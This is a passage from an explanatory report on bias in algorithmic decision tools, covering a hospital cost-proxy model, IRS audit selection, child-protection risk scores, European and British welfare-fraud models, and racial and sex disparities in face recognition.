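Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with the same score. If the hospital had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health, 29.2% would have been Black.

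The manufacturer had reasons to predict cost. Programmes like this one exist partly to save money, insurers record spending accurately, and the Society of Actuaries used cost to judge the ten leading models. But the programmes mostly prevent medical crises and do not lower overall spending, so avoidable cost would have been a better target even for a hospital that wanted to save money.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. A new target that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a trial, and the paper does not report how later versions performed in hospitals.

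A count of chronic conditions is also only a stand-in for health. It includes only conditions a doctor has diagnosed, so if Black patients see doctors less often, the count misses some of their illness and the true bias is larger. The sickest patients also may not be the ones who would gain most from extra care.

### Tax audits: which mistakes count

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race. According to Stanford's artificial intelligence institute, HAI, a 2021 presidential order on racial equity led Treasury economists to work with a Stanford team on anonymised returns. In the resulting paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits.

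They estimated race with a version of BISG that adds first names. In the earlier example, the hypothetical applicant's surname and district gave odds of 8 to 3 that the person was Black. If the applicant's first name is three times as common among Black people as among white people, the odds become 24 to 3 and the probability rises from 73% to 89%.

Because errors in estimated race can distort a gap in either direction, the researchers calculated it in two ways:

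- The low estimate splits each taxpayer between the two groups according to the estimated probability, which blurs them. It gave audit rates of 1.24% and 0.43%, a gap of 0.81 percentage points.
- The high estimate fits a straight line to the audit rate as the probability of being Black rises from 0 to 100%. It exaggerates the gap if the IRS more often audits people with certain names and addresses whatever their race. It gave 1.34 points.

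Voter records for about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers, most of which state race, supported the assumption that the true disparity lies between the two estimates. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

Most of the gap came from people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers that is larger for those with children. Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims but faced 43% of the audits of those claims, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers*. An audit can be hard on these families because the IRS usually freezes the refund until the audit ends.

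The IRS chose about three-quarters of these audits with a system called the Dependent Database, which combines fixed rules with risk scores and selects returns without human review. It was built to find people who overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to those who owe no tax, and not people who underpaid by hiding income.

To avoid the problem of selective labels, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits that the IRS conducted on randomly selected taxpayers for research. They simulated auditing the same share of credit claimants, about 1.45%, with different prediction targets. They also simulated perfect prediction, which no tax authority could achieve. The rates below use the low estimate.

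| How claimants are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Credit overclaims, perfect prediction | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Total unpaid tax, perfect prediction | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the model's target from overclaimed credits to all unpaid tax reversed the disparity. Black claimants made mistakes about which children they could claim more often than other claimants (27% against 16%). The rules are strict. For example, an unmarried man who supports his partner's child often cannot claim the child. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

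An agency must also choose whether to select returns by the chance of an error or by the dollars at stake. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of a $2,000 mistake and another has a 30% chance of a $20,000 one. An agency that wants to avoid fruitless audits would pick the first, even though the second would bring in more on average ($6,000 against $1,800). GAO's *Tax Enforcement* found that the IRS judged the Dependent Database mainly by how many audits led to no change, a measure that favours the first return.

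Daniel Ho, who led the Stanford team, named this preference for small, near-certain claims as one factor in comments to CNN that KTVZ carried. But the choice between predicting the chance of an error and predicting its dollar amount does not explain the racial gap by itself, because the gap depended on which dollars the target included. When the team considered only overclaimed credits, that choice did not drive the disparity. One likely reason is that each credit has a maximum, while hidden income does not.

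Switching the model to predict total unpaid tax would make the average audit more expensive. Returns with substantial business income would grow from 3% to 93% of these audits, and auditing one cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other credit claims. The additional tax found would exceed the additional cost, but an agency with a fixed number of examiners would have to do fewer audits.

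### What the IRS did next

In a letter to the Senate, the IRS (2023) said its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised far fewer postal audits of refundable credits, changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and began testing two other ways of selecting returns.

Missing data also contributed. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is a child's parent. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) notes that these records are more often incomplete for Black taxpayers. The IRS also blamed dishonest tax preparers. It estimated that Black taxpayers made up 20% of people claiming the credit and 26% of claimants who used high-risk preparers, a difference far smaller than the gap in audits. The subcommittee could not verify this explanation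 or assess whether the new scoring system would work.

In May 2025, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) similarly confirmed in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* that the IRS had cut these audits and tested two new models but did not yet have results. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

After staff cuts, the IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. Its research unit also lost 63 employees who worked on AI (The Washington Times, 2026). Hood found in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (September 2026) that middle earners were still the least likely to be audited. This finding is about income, so it does not show whether the racial gap has closed.

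### A childhood alert system that predicted separation

In child protection, the most important outcome is also the hardest to record. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe one of the unpublished audits by their organisation, Eticas. In 2019 and 2020, Eticas examined a national alert system in an unnamed Latin American country. The system used a learned model with 280 variables to score 3.9 million children. Each month, local childhood offices in pilot areas received a list of the children in the top 5%.

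The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family, but officials presented the score as the child's risk of having their rights violated. The developers had tested five targets and chosen this one because the model could predict it best. Many abused or neglected children never enter such a programme, because it has no places, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore prioritised children who resembled the agency's past cases.

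More than 95% of the model's alerts concern children who will stay at home, despite its high reported AUC of 0.94. Only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated from their families, and at the threshold in use the model found 73% of them. Among 100,000 children, it would produce 5,000 alerts, identifying 219 of the 300 children whom the agency will separate from their families and missing the other 81. Some of the flagged children who stay at home may still need help, but predicting separation does not show which ones.

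The auditors also found that scores rose as parents' education and municipal income fell. Indigenous children had higher predicted risk than others, although the developers had left indigenous status out of the model. Children with a relative who had been through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high score, which shows how heavily the score depended on earlier contact with the state. These gaps do not prove that the scores were wrong, since poverty and family history may be linked to real danger.

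Nobody outside can check these results, and Eticas had publicly warned that the model would detect poverty before it was hired to examine it.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a similar target but has let outside researchers study the results. Since August 2016, its hotline staff have seen a score from 1 to 20 when someone reports suspected neglect or abuse. The score comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a learned model that estimates the chance that the child will enter foster care within two years. Staff then decide whether to send an investigator. Foster care depends on what caseworkers and judges do as well as on what happens at home, so if they treat some families more harshly, the model will rate those families as riskier.

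In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of hotline decisions. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9%. In interviews, staff said they weighed the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limits.

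Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) evaluated the tool for the county, with more favourable results. After the county introduced the tool, staff identified more children who needed further help, and the gap between case-opening rates for Black and white families narrowed. These findings are compatible with the later study, which compared staff using the tool with the tool on its own. The evaluation compared staff before and after they had the tool, so other changes in the same years could have affected the results.

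Staff in Allegheny also seem to have caught more of the model's mistakes than the hospital's doctors did. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. But a faulty score is easier to notice than a faulty target, because a faulty target affects every case in the same way.

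### Testing a target before use

The simplest test for an operator, which Obermeyer and colleagues ran, is to train the same model on several plausible targets and compare the people each version selects. If the versions are about equally accurate but select very different groups, choosing between them is a policy decision, and modellers should not make it by picking whichever outcome is easiest to predict.

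People with equal scores should be equally badly off on some measure that the model did not predict and the operator does not control. At the hospital, blood tests provided such a measure. For the Allegheny tool, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2020) used hospital records and found that children with the highest scores were treated for injuries more often. This suggests that the score reflects real danger and not only the county's own practices, though two of the researchers had designed the tool. A full test for bias would compare injury rates for Black and white children with the same score.

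Outcomes from a random sample, such as the IRS's research audits, can also help show how much of a gap comes from a bad target and how much from bad predictions. The actual gap among credit claimants was 1.96 percentage points. Perfect prediction of overclaimed credits would still have left a gap of 1.08 points, so a more accurate model with the same target could have removed less than half of the actual gap.

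Child-protection agencies cannot investigate families at random, because an investigation can itself harm a family. They have to rely on outside records such as hospital visits, and a neglected child whom nobody takes to a doctor will be missing from those too.

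## Benefit-fraud models: nationality, gender and neighbourhood

Welfare agencies also use risk scores to decide whose benefits to investigate. Unlike child-protection agencies, they can check some people at random, but a check can still harm someone who has done nothing wrong.

### How a model ranks claimants

Suppose a benefits office trains a model on 10,000 past investigations to predict whether an investigator will find something wrong. The office then uses the model to score everyone now on benefits and ranks them from highest to lowest. If its investigators have time for 1,000 checks a year, the threshold for investigation is the score of the 1,000th person on the list.

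Some of the office's past cases came from anonymous tips and others from campaigns against a particular group, such as young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Because the cases were not chosen at random, the records reflect where investigators looked as well as where the problems were. "Something wrong" usually includes honest mistakes as well as fraud.

In Rotterdam, investigators could ask for bank statements or visit people's homes, where they reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. In Amsterdam, a check can delay payments to people who have little else to live on. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, says in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) that more than half of its investigations of applications find no wrongdoing, and that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed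 people".

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays parents part of the cost of day care, up to 96% for those on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. The system is open to abuse because the government pays in advance and works out the exact amount later. Around 2013, the Netherlands learned that a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) cites this affair as one reason attitudes to benefit fraud hardened.

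In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, began using a machine-learning model to pick out applications likely to be wrong. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data-protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes the model. Training on correct and incorrect applications produced a points table with several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the day-care centre. Each month, staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications but could not see which indicators had raised a score.

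One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. In May 2018, its values for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were nine points apart. The head of the benefits office said that not being Dutch raised the estimated risk but could not produce a high score by itself. The tax authority stopped using the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer improved the predictions.

Nationality has a lawful use in this scheme, since foreigners must be living in the Netherlands legally to get the benefit, and the residence rules depend on their nationality. But the model had no indicator for legal residence. The data-protection authority concluded that the tax authority did not need nationality in the model, and that using it there was discriminatory because it had no objective justification.

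The regulator found two other violations. The tax authority had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it did not need. It had also searched for organised fraud by nationality. In one case, after a warning about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, it retrieved data on all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. The model itself treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, although accounts of the affair often say that it targeted people with dual nationality. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

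Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model racial profiling. The government replied that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to accept, since an applicant's citizenship changed their score.

The worst damage to families came after selection. The tax authority suspended their payments and asked for more evidence, but often refused to say what was missing. It could demand back everything it had paid because of one missing signature on the day-care contract. If two families each spent €15,000 a year on day care and forgot to sign, the richer family, which had received a smaller benefit, would have to repay about €5,000 and the poorer one €14,400.

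If staff had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, the tax authority assumed without checking that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The parent then lost the right to repay in instalments. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes or jobs. Nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years, most of them migrants or migrants' children, according to the Pulitzer Center article. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, after promising each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000.

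The model probably did not select most of these parents. At 100 applications a month, staff would have reviewed 7,200 in six years, and not every review led to an accusation. They may have reviewed more, because the tax authority also said it checked nearly every application scoring above 0.8. But the authority had other ways of finding suspects, including investigations of whole day-care providers.

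The recovery rules required a family to repay everything it had received if a contract was unsigned. Removing nationality from the model would have changed who was checked, but not how much they had to repay. Under fairer rules, many of the people selected would have had only a small error to correct, although the model would still have discriminated. Amnesty International describes the model as a small part of the affair.

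### Rotterdam: changing one trait at a time

Journalists were able to examine a welfare-fraud model in Rotterdam much more closely. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that worked with the magazine WIRED, contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam handed over its model. The city refused to release the training data but sent charts summarising it. The reporters found the records of nearly 13,000 people, without names or postcodes, which the city had accidentally left in the code behind the charts.

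Rotterdam built the model with the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 people on welfare. Each year the city investigated the people with the highest scores, an average of 1,000. The version the reporters tested had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, marital status and money problems. About 20 inputs concerned language, and others recorded caseworkers' personal impressions, including of how a claimant looked.

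The model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine tests to a person, such as whether the person is a woman. Each result determines the next test, and the final result leads to a number. Each new tree was trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model adds up the trees' numbers and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Because later tests depend on earlier results, the same trait can raise one person's score more than another's.

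To isolate the effect of sex, the reporters made one copy of the data with everyone listed as a man and another with everyone listed as a woman. They left the other inputs unchanged and ran both copies through the model. They counted a score as high if it would have been in the top 10% of scores in the original data. The model gave high scores to 1.25 times as many people when they were listed as women as when they were listed as men.

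The change raised the average score by about 0.02, but even a small increase can move someone a long way up a ranking. A man with 600 of the city's 30,000 recipients scoring up to 0.02 above him would move up about 600 places if his file said he was a woman.

Language had a larger effect. When the reporters changed all the inputs on Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to get a high score as people with good Dutch. Age was the most important input. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, with younger people scoring higher.

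Parents scored high mainly because of traits that often go with having children, such as a past relationship. In the original data, their share of the high scores was almost 1.7 times their share of the whole group. But when the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the number of high scores was only 9% above the normal level.

The reporters also changed several traits at once. A person sharing a home with three others in Delfshaven, where nearly 70% of residents have a migration background, scored higher than someone living alone in a district with fewer migrants. Because household size also differed, this comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the district. When the reporters changed everyone's data to describe a migrant mother, the model was more than five times as likely to flag people as when they changed it to describe a single Dutch man.

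These tests prove that the traits affected the scores, but not that the scores were wrong. The city withheld the results of past investigations, so Lighthouse Reports could not tell whether women or people with poor Dutch broke the rules more often. There is clearer reason to doubt the high scores for young people, because the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

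The model was also weak overall. The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than random selection at identifying violations. Random checks found a violation in about 21% of cases, so the model would find one in about 32%. One expert who reviewed its accuracy curve called it "essentially random guessing", which is a little too harsh if the city's figure is right.

Rotterdam largely agreed with the findings. It said its checks were meant to catch changes in people's circumstances before they had to repay large sums. It had changed the inputs four times without removing the bias, and it suspended the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published their results. The city also acknowledged that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language indirect discrimination, but this is its general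 view, not a ruling on Rotterdam.

### Sweden: the results without the model

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency would not release its machine-learning model or say how many people it had flagged. But the agency's supervisory body gave Lighthouse Reports results from 2017 that it had obtained for its own review. *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes 6,129 investigations of parents who had claimed an allowance for staying home with a sick child. The model chose 5,082 of them, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random.

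The random cases show how often each group really makes mistakes, so the reporters could estimate error rates, which they could not do in Rotterdam. Each figure in the table is the first group's rate divided by the second's.

| Groups compared | Selected by the model | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
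| Without and with a degree | 3.3 | 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | 3 | 1.09 |

The evidence is strongest for women. In the random sample, they made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often, and the women it selected were less likely to have made a mistake.

Whether the model appears biased against people with a foreign background depends on the measure, as it did with COMPAS. Among the people the model selected, those with a foreign background were more likely to have made a mistake than those with a Swedish background, so an agency that looks only at predictive value would see no bias against them. But among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be investigated as those with a Swedish background. People with a foreign background also accounted for a larger share of the people selected than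 of the mistakes in the random sample.

Such large gaps can come from small differences in scores, because the agency investigated only about 0.5% of applicants. Suppose the scores in two groups follow bell curves, and the second group's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher. A threshold that selects half of the first group selects 62% of the second, or 1.2 times the share. A threshold that selects 0.5% of the first group selects 1.1% of the second, more than twice the share.

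The supervisory body concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally. The agency rejected this conclusion and later designed its own test. A group fails the first step if its share of the people selected is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so they could make up just over 22% of the people selected without failing this step. The agency could then investigate about 3.5 women for every man. When the reporters applied the test to the 2017 data, only the comparison by education failed the first step. That comparison passed the second step, so the agency would not have had to change the model.

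The agency also overstated how much of the problem was fraud. Its staff checked a random sample of applications for days the agency had paid incorrectly. It labelled any application with two or more such days as fraud, without checking whether the parent had meant to cheat. This rule classed nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes as fraudulent. With a threshold of four days, the share would have been about 6%. The agency said it kept the model secret because publishing details might help people cheat.

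The agency did not dispute the reporters' calculations. It said its models were more accurate than random selection, and that being wrongly selected was no disadvantage because a person always made the final decision. The figures are from 2017, and the agency refused to provide newer ones, so the gaps may have changed since.

### Britain and France: partial evidence

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for an advance if they cannot pay their bills before the first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to decide which requests staff should check for fraud. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, according to its *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

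The department tested the model for fairness in February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the test found statistically significant disparities for every trait it examined (age, disability, marital status and nationality). The test did not cover race, sex, religion or sexual orientation. The department blacked out parts of the analysis before releasing it, so readers could not tell which age groups or nationalities were worse off, or whether disabled people were more or less likely to be wrongly selected.

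With hundreds of thousands of requests, even a tiny gap would be statistically significant. The department expected some of the gaps for age and disability because it linked these traits to higher Universal Credit payments. It had "no immediate concerns" about unfair treatment, partly because staff make every decision. Outsiders cannot judge whether this assessment is justified without the figures.

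Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* reports that, after criticism from a parliamentary committee, the department promised to publish its analysis of bias. The assessment appeared in July 2025. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes the assessment's finding that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals.

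In August 2026 the IMA (2026), a British watchdog for citizens' rights, said the department had shown it classified information about the model, which satisfied it that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor". Both findings can be true, because other inputs may correlate with nationality, or the groups may differ in how often their requests are fraudulent. The watchdog could not publish what it saw, so its assurance is hard to check.

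There is less evidence about the model that France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, uses to select people for checks. In 2025 campaigners were taking the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminates against disabled people and those on low incomes. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* also says that algorithms in Denmark and France gave higher risk scores for nationality or low income. These remain allegations, but the agency has little evidence to answer them with. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says CNAF confirmed that it had never audited the model for bias.

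### Human review as a defence

The Swedish and British agencies both argue that their models are safe because people make the decisions. Human review can prevent wrongful refusals, but it cannot undo the investigation. If a model flags 85 of 10,000 women and 50 of 10,000 men who have made no mistakes, a ratio of 1.7 as in Sweden, 35 more women than men are investigated, even if all of them are cleared. For someone who needs an advance to buy food, a week's wait can be serious even if the advance is approved.

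Reviewers also make mistakes, and a high score may influence them. Staff at the Dutch tax authority knew that the model had selected an application but not why, so they could not discount a score raised because the applicant was foreign. The DWP's 2024 analysis did not mention automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too much. Review can help, as staff in Allegheny County narrowed the racial gap in their model's recommendations, but an agency has to measure its effect to know whether it does.

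Staff review cannot correct the model's omissions either, because staff who check only flagged people never see the mistakes of people the model did not flag. Rotterdam and Sweden both carried out random checks, which help to find those mistakes.

In May 2026 the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism recommended that the government stop using data to profile people for fraud and crime until it has safeguards in place. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that the commission cited the childcare affair and the checks on student grants. The commission accepted that a halt would cause significant difficulties for government agencies.

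### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam had already tried to build such safeguards into a model called Smart Check. The city began designing it in 2019, aiming to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find a higher share of faulty applications and treat people more fairly than caseworkers did. It consulted outside experts and gave journalists several versions of the model. Because of privacy law, the city kept the applicants' records in-house and ran the journalists' tests itself.

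Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, age, nationality and postcode. The city chose a type of model that shows how much each input adds to a score. Applicants who scored above 0.56 were referred to an investigator.

A council representing people on benefits opposed the project, saying that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city dropped some inputs, including age, but continued the project.

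The city then tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 60.4% | 66.7% |

Amsterdam chose the second row as its measure of fairness because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of wrongful investigations. On this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. But their false positive rate, which counts only people whose applications did not need investigating, was 1.7 times as high. The gap was smaller on the city's measure because fewer non-Dutch applicants had applications that did not need investigating (about 40%, against 53% of Dutch applicants).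 Predictive value was higher for non-Dutch applicants, meaning that flags were more often correct for them.

People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more and others less. Suppose the data contain 600 Western and 400 non-Western applicants, and investigators found problems with 300 of the first group (50%) and 260 of the second (65%). The overall rate is 56%. A standard method chooses weights that give both groups this rate:

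| | Problem found | No problem found |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 300 cases × 1.12 = 336 | 300 cases × 0.88 = 264 |
| Non-Western | 260 cases × 0.86 = 224 | 140 cases × 1.26 = 176 |

After weighting, the share is 56% in both groups (336 of 600 and 224 of 400). The model no longer gains accuracy from an input merely because it reveals whether someone is non-Western. Weighting removes some of past investigators' bias if they were harsher on non-Western applicants, but it makes the training data less realistic if the groups really differed.

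In the city's tests, the new weights nearly closed the gap between the rates at which Western and non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged. But they widened the gap in the share of each group's flags that were wrong, as the theorems behind the COMPAS dispute would suggest. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, whom it already wrongly flagged more often than others, and the city had not checked for this.

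Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few agencies do before introducing a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the original model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals. The reweighted model's results encouraged the city to use Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications between June and August 2023.

In the pilot, Smart Check now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It led to more investigations, not fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one.

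The extra investigations probably happened because problem cases were much more common in the training data than among real applications. Investigators had found problems in more than half of the training cases, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. If 7% of real applications deserve investigation, compared with 50% in training, the model's scores overstate the risk. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1. Multiplying by 7/93 to allow for the lower base rate gives odds of about 0.096 to 1, or a risk of 9%. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias had changed direction.

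Chance may have played a part in that. If the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be about 22% higher, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. If it wrongly flagged three times as many people of each sex, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The applicants in the pilot may also have differed from those in the earlier tests.

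The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another year to improve the model, although he admitted the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Applications went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that stopping was "a bit like no decision", because the old process was biased too. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

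## Face recognition in policing: unequal accuracy by skin colour and sex

Face-recognition software scores how alike two photographs are, whereas the scores described so far estimate the likelihood of events such as a default or a new arrest. Police use the software to identify people caught on camera. A match can lead officers to a specific person's home, rather than to a street as a place-based crime forecast does. Government laboratories in the United States and Britain have found that many of these systems wrongly match Black people, Asian people and women more often than white men.

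### From a camera image to a suspect

When a shop's camera films a thief, an officer can search stored police photographs (the gallery) for a match to a still from the video (the probe). The software finds the face in the still, and a neural network turns it into a list of numbers. Two photos of the same person should produce similar lists. The software then scores how similar the probe's list is to the list for each photo in the gallery.

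*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes two ways police can use these scores. They can ask for a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight most similar faces, and will get that many however low the scores are, even if the thief has never been in the gallery. Or they can set a threshold and see only the faces that score above it. In either case, an officer compares the candidates with the probe and may pass one to an investigator.

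A false positive here occurs when police search for someone who is not in the gallery and the system still returns a candidate above the threshold. The error puts the person in the returned photo at risk, not the person police are looking for.

Even very accurate face recognition software can return several strangers when it searches a large database. If it wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a search of 5 million photos will return five false candidates on average.

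As in the Swedish benefit checks, a single threshold can turn a small difference in average scores into a large gap between groups. Suppose the similarity scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average is 0.30 for two strangers from group A and 0.35 for two from group B, because the software is slightly worse at telling group B's faces apart. A threshold of 0.80 is then 5 standard deviations above the average for A and 4.5 above the average for B. Two strangers from A will pass it about once in 3.5 million comparisons, and two from B about once in 290,000. If the gallery holds a million photos of each group, a search for someone from A returns an average of 0.3 false candidates from that group, and a search for someone from B returns 3.4.

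*FRTE Demographics*, a page by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that scores can shift when the training photos include too few people from a group, causing false positives, in which the software matches photos of two different people. These errors occur even with excellent photos. Bad lighting or a badly placed camera mostly causes false negatives, in which the software fails to match two photos of the same person.

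### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of bias in face software, tested gender classification rather than face recognition. It covered products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as a man's or a woman's.

The researchers collected official photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had a wide range of skin colours and many women in parliament. A dermatologist gave each face a final label from six skin types, and the researchers compared the three lighter types with the three darker ones. The table gives the share of each group whose sex the software got wrong in 2017.

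| | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

A company could have truthfully advertised an overall accuracy of 88% to 94% without revealing any of this.

The European photos tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the South African members separately, since their photos were consistent and their skin colours varied. In that group, Microsoft's software made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

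The researchers could not establish the cause, because the companies did not describe their training data. They suggested that the software may have been trained on too few examples of certain face shapes or styles of dress and hair, and that dark skin alone might not be responsible.

### The American laboratory's tests

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, objected that critics had widely cited studies of sex classification as evidence against face recognition. Their own study for NIST tested recognition directly by running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people from US police, visa, immigration and border records.

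False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In one-to-one comparisons of good-quality immigration photos, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. In American mugshots, the rates were highest for American Indians and also raised for Black and Asian people. When photos were searched against a gallery, NIST found more false positives for African American women, according to its press release, reprinted in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019).

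Rates of missed matches (false negatives) usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate, so the software was good at finding a Black suspect who was in the gallery. But it was also more likely to return an innocent Black person instead of the suspect.

Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. This supports the explanation based on training data, since Chinese developers probably trained their software on more East Asian faces. The NIST team did not retrain any algorithm to test this explanation.

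Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that demographic gaps persist in NIST's latest one-to-one results. According to Grother's June 2026 presentation, a one-to-one algorithm from the company Innovatrics wrongly matched two young men from Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two from Ghana about once in 1,550.

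### The British police search tool

British police run around 25,000 face recognition searches a month on about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software comes from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the government published that December, describes a test of the version the police were using.

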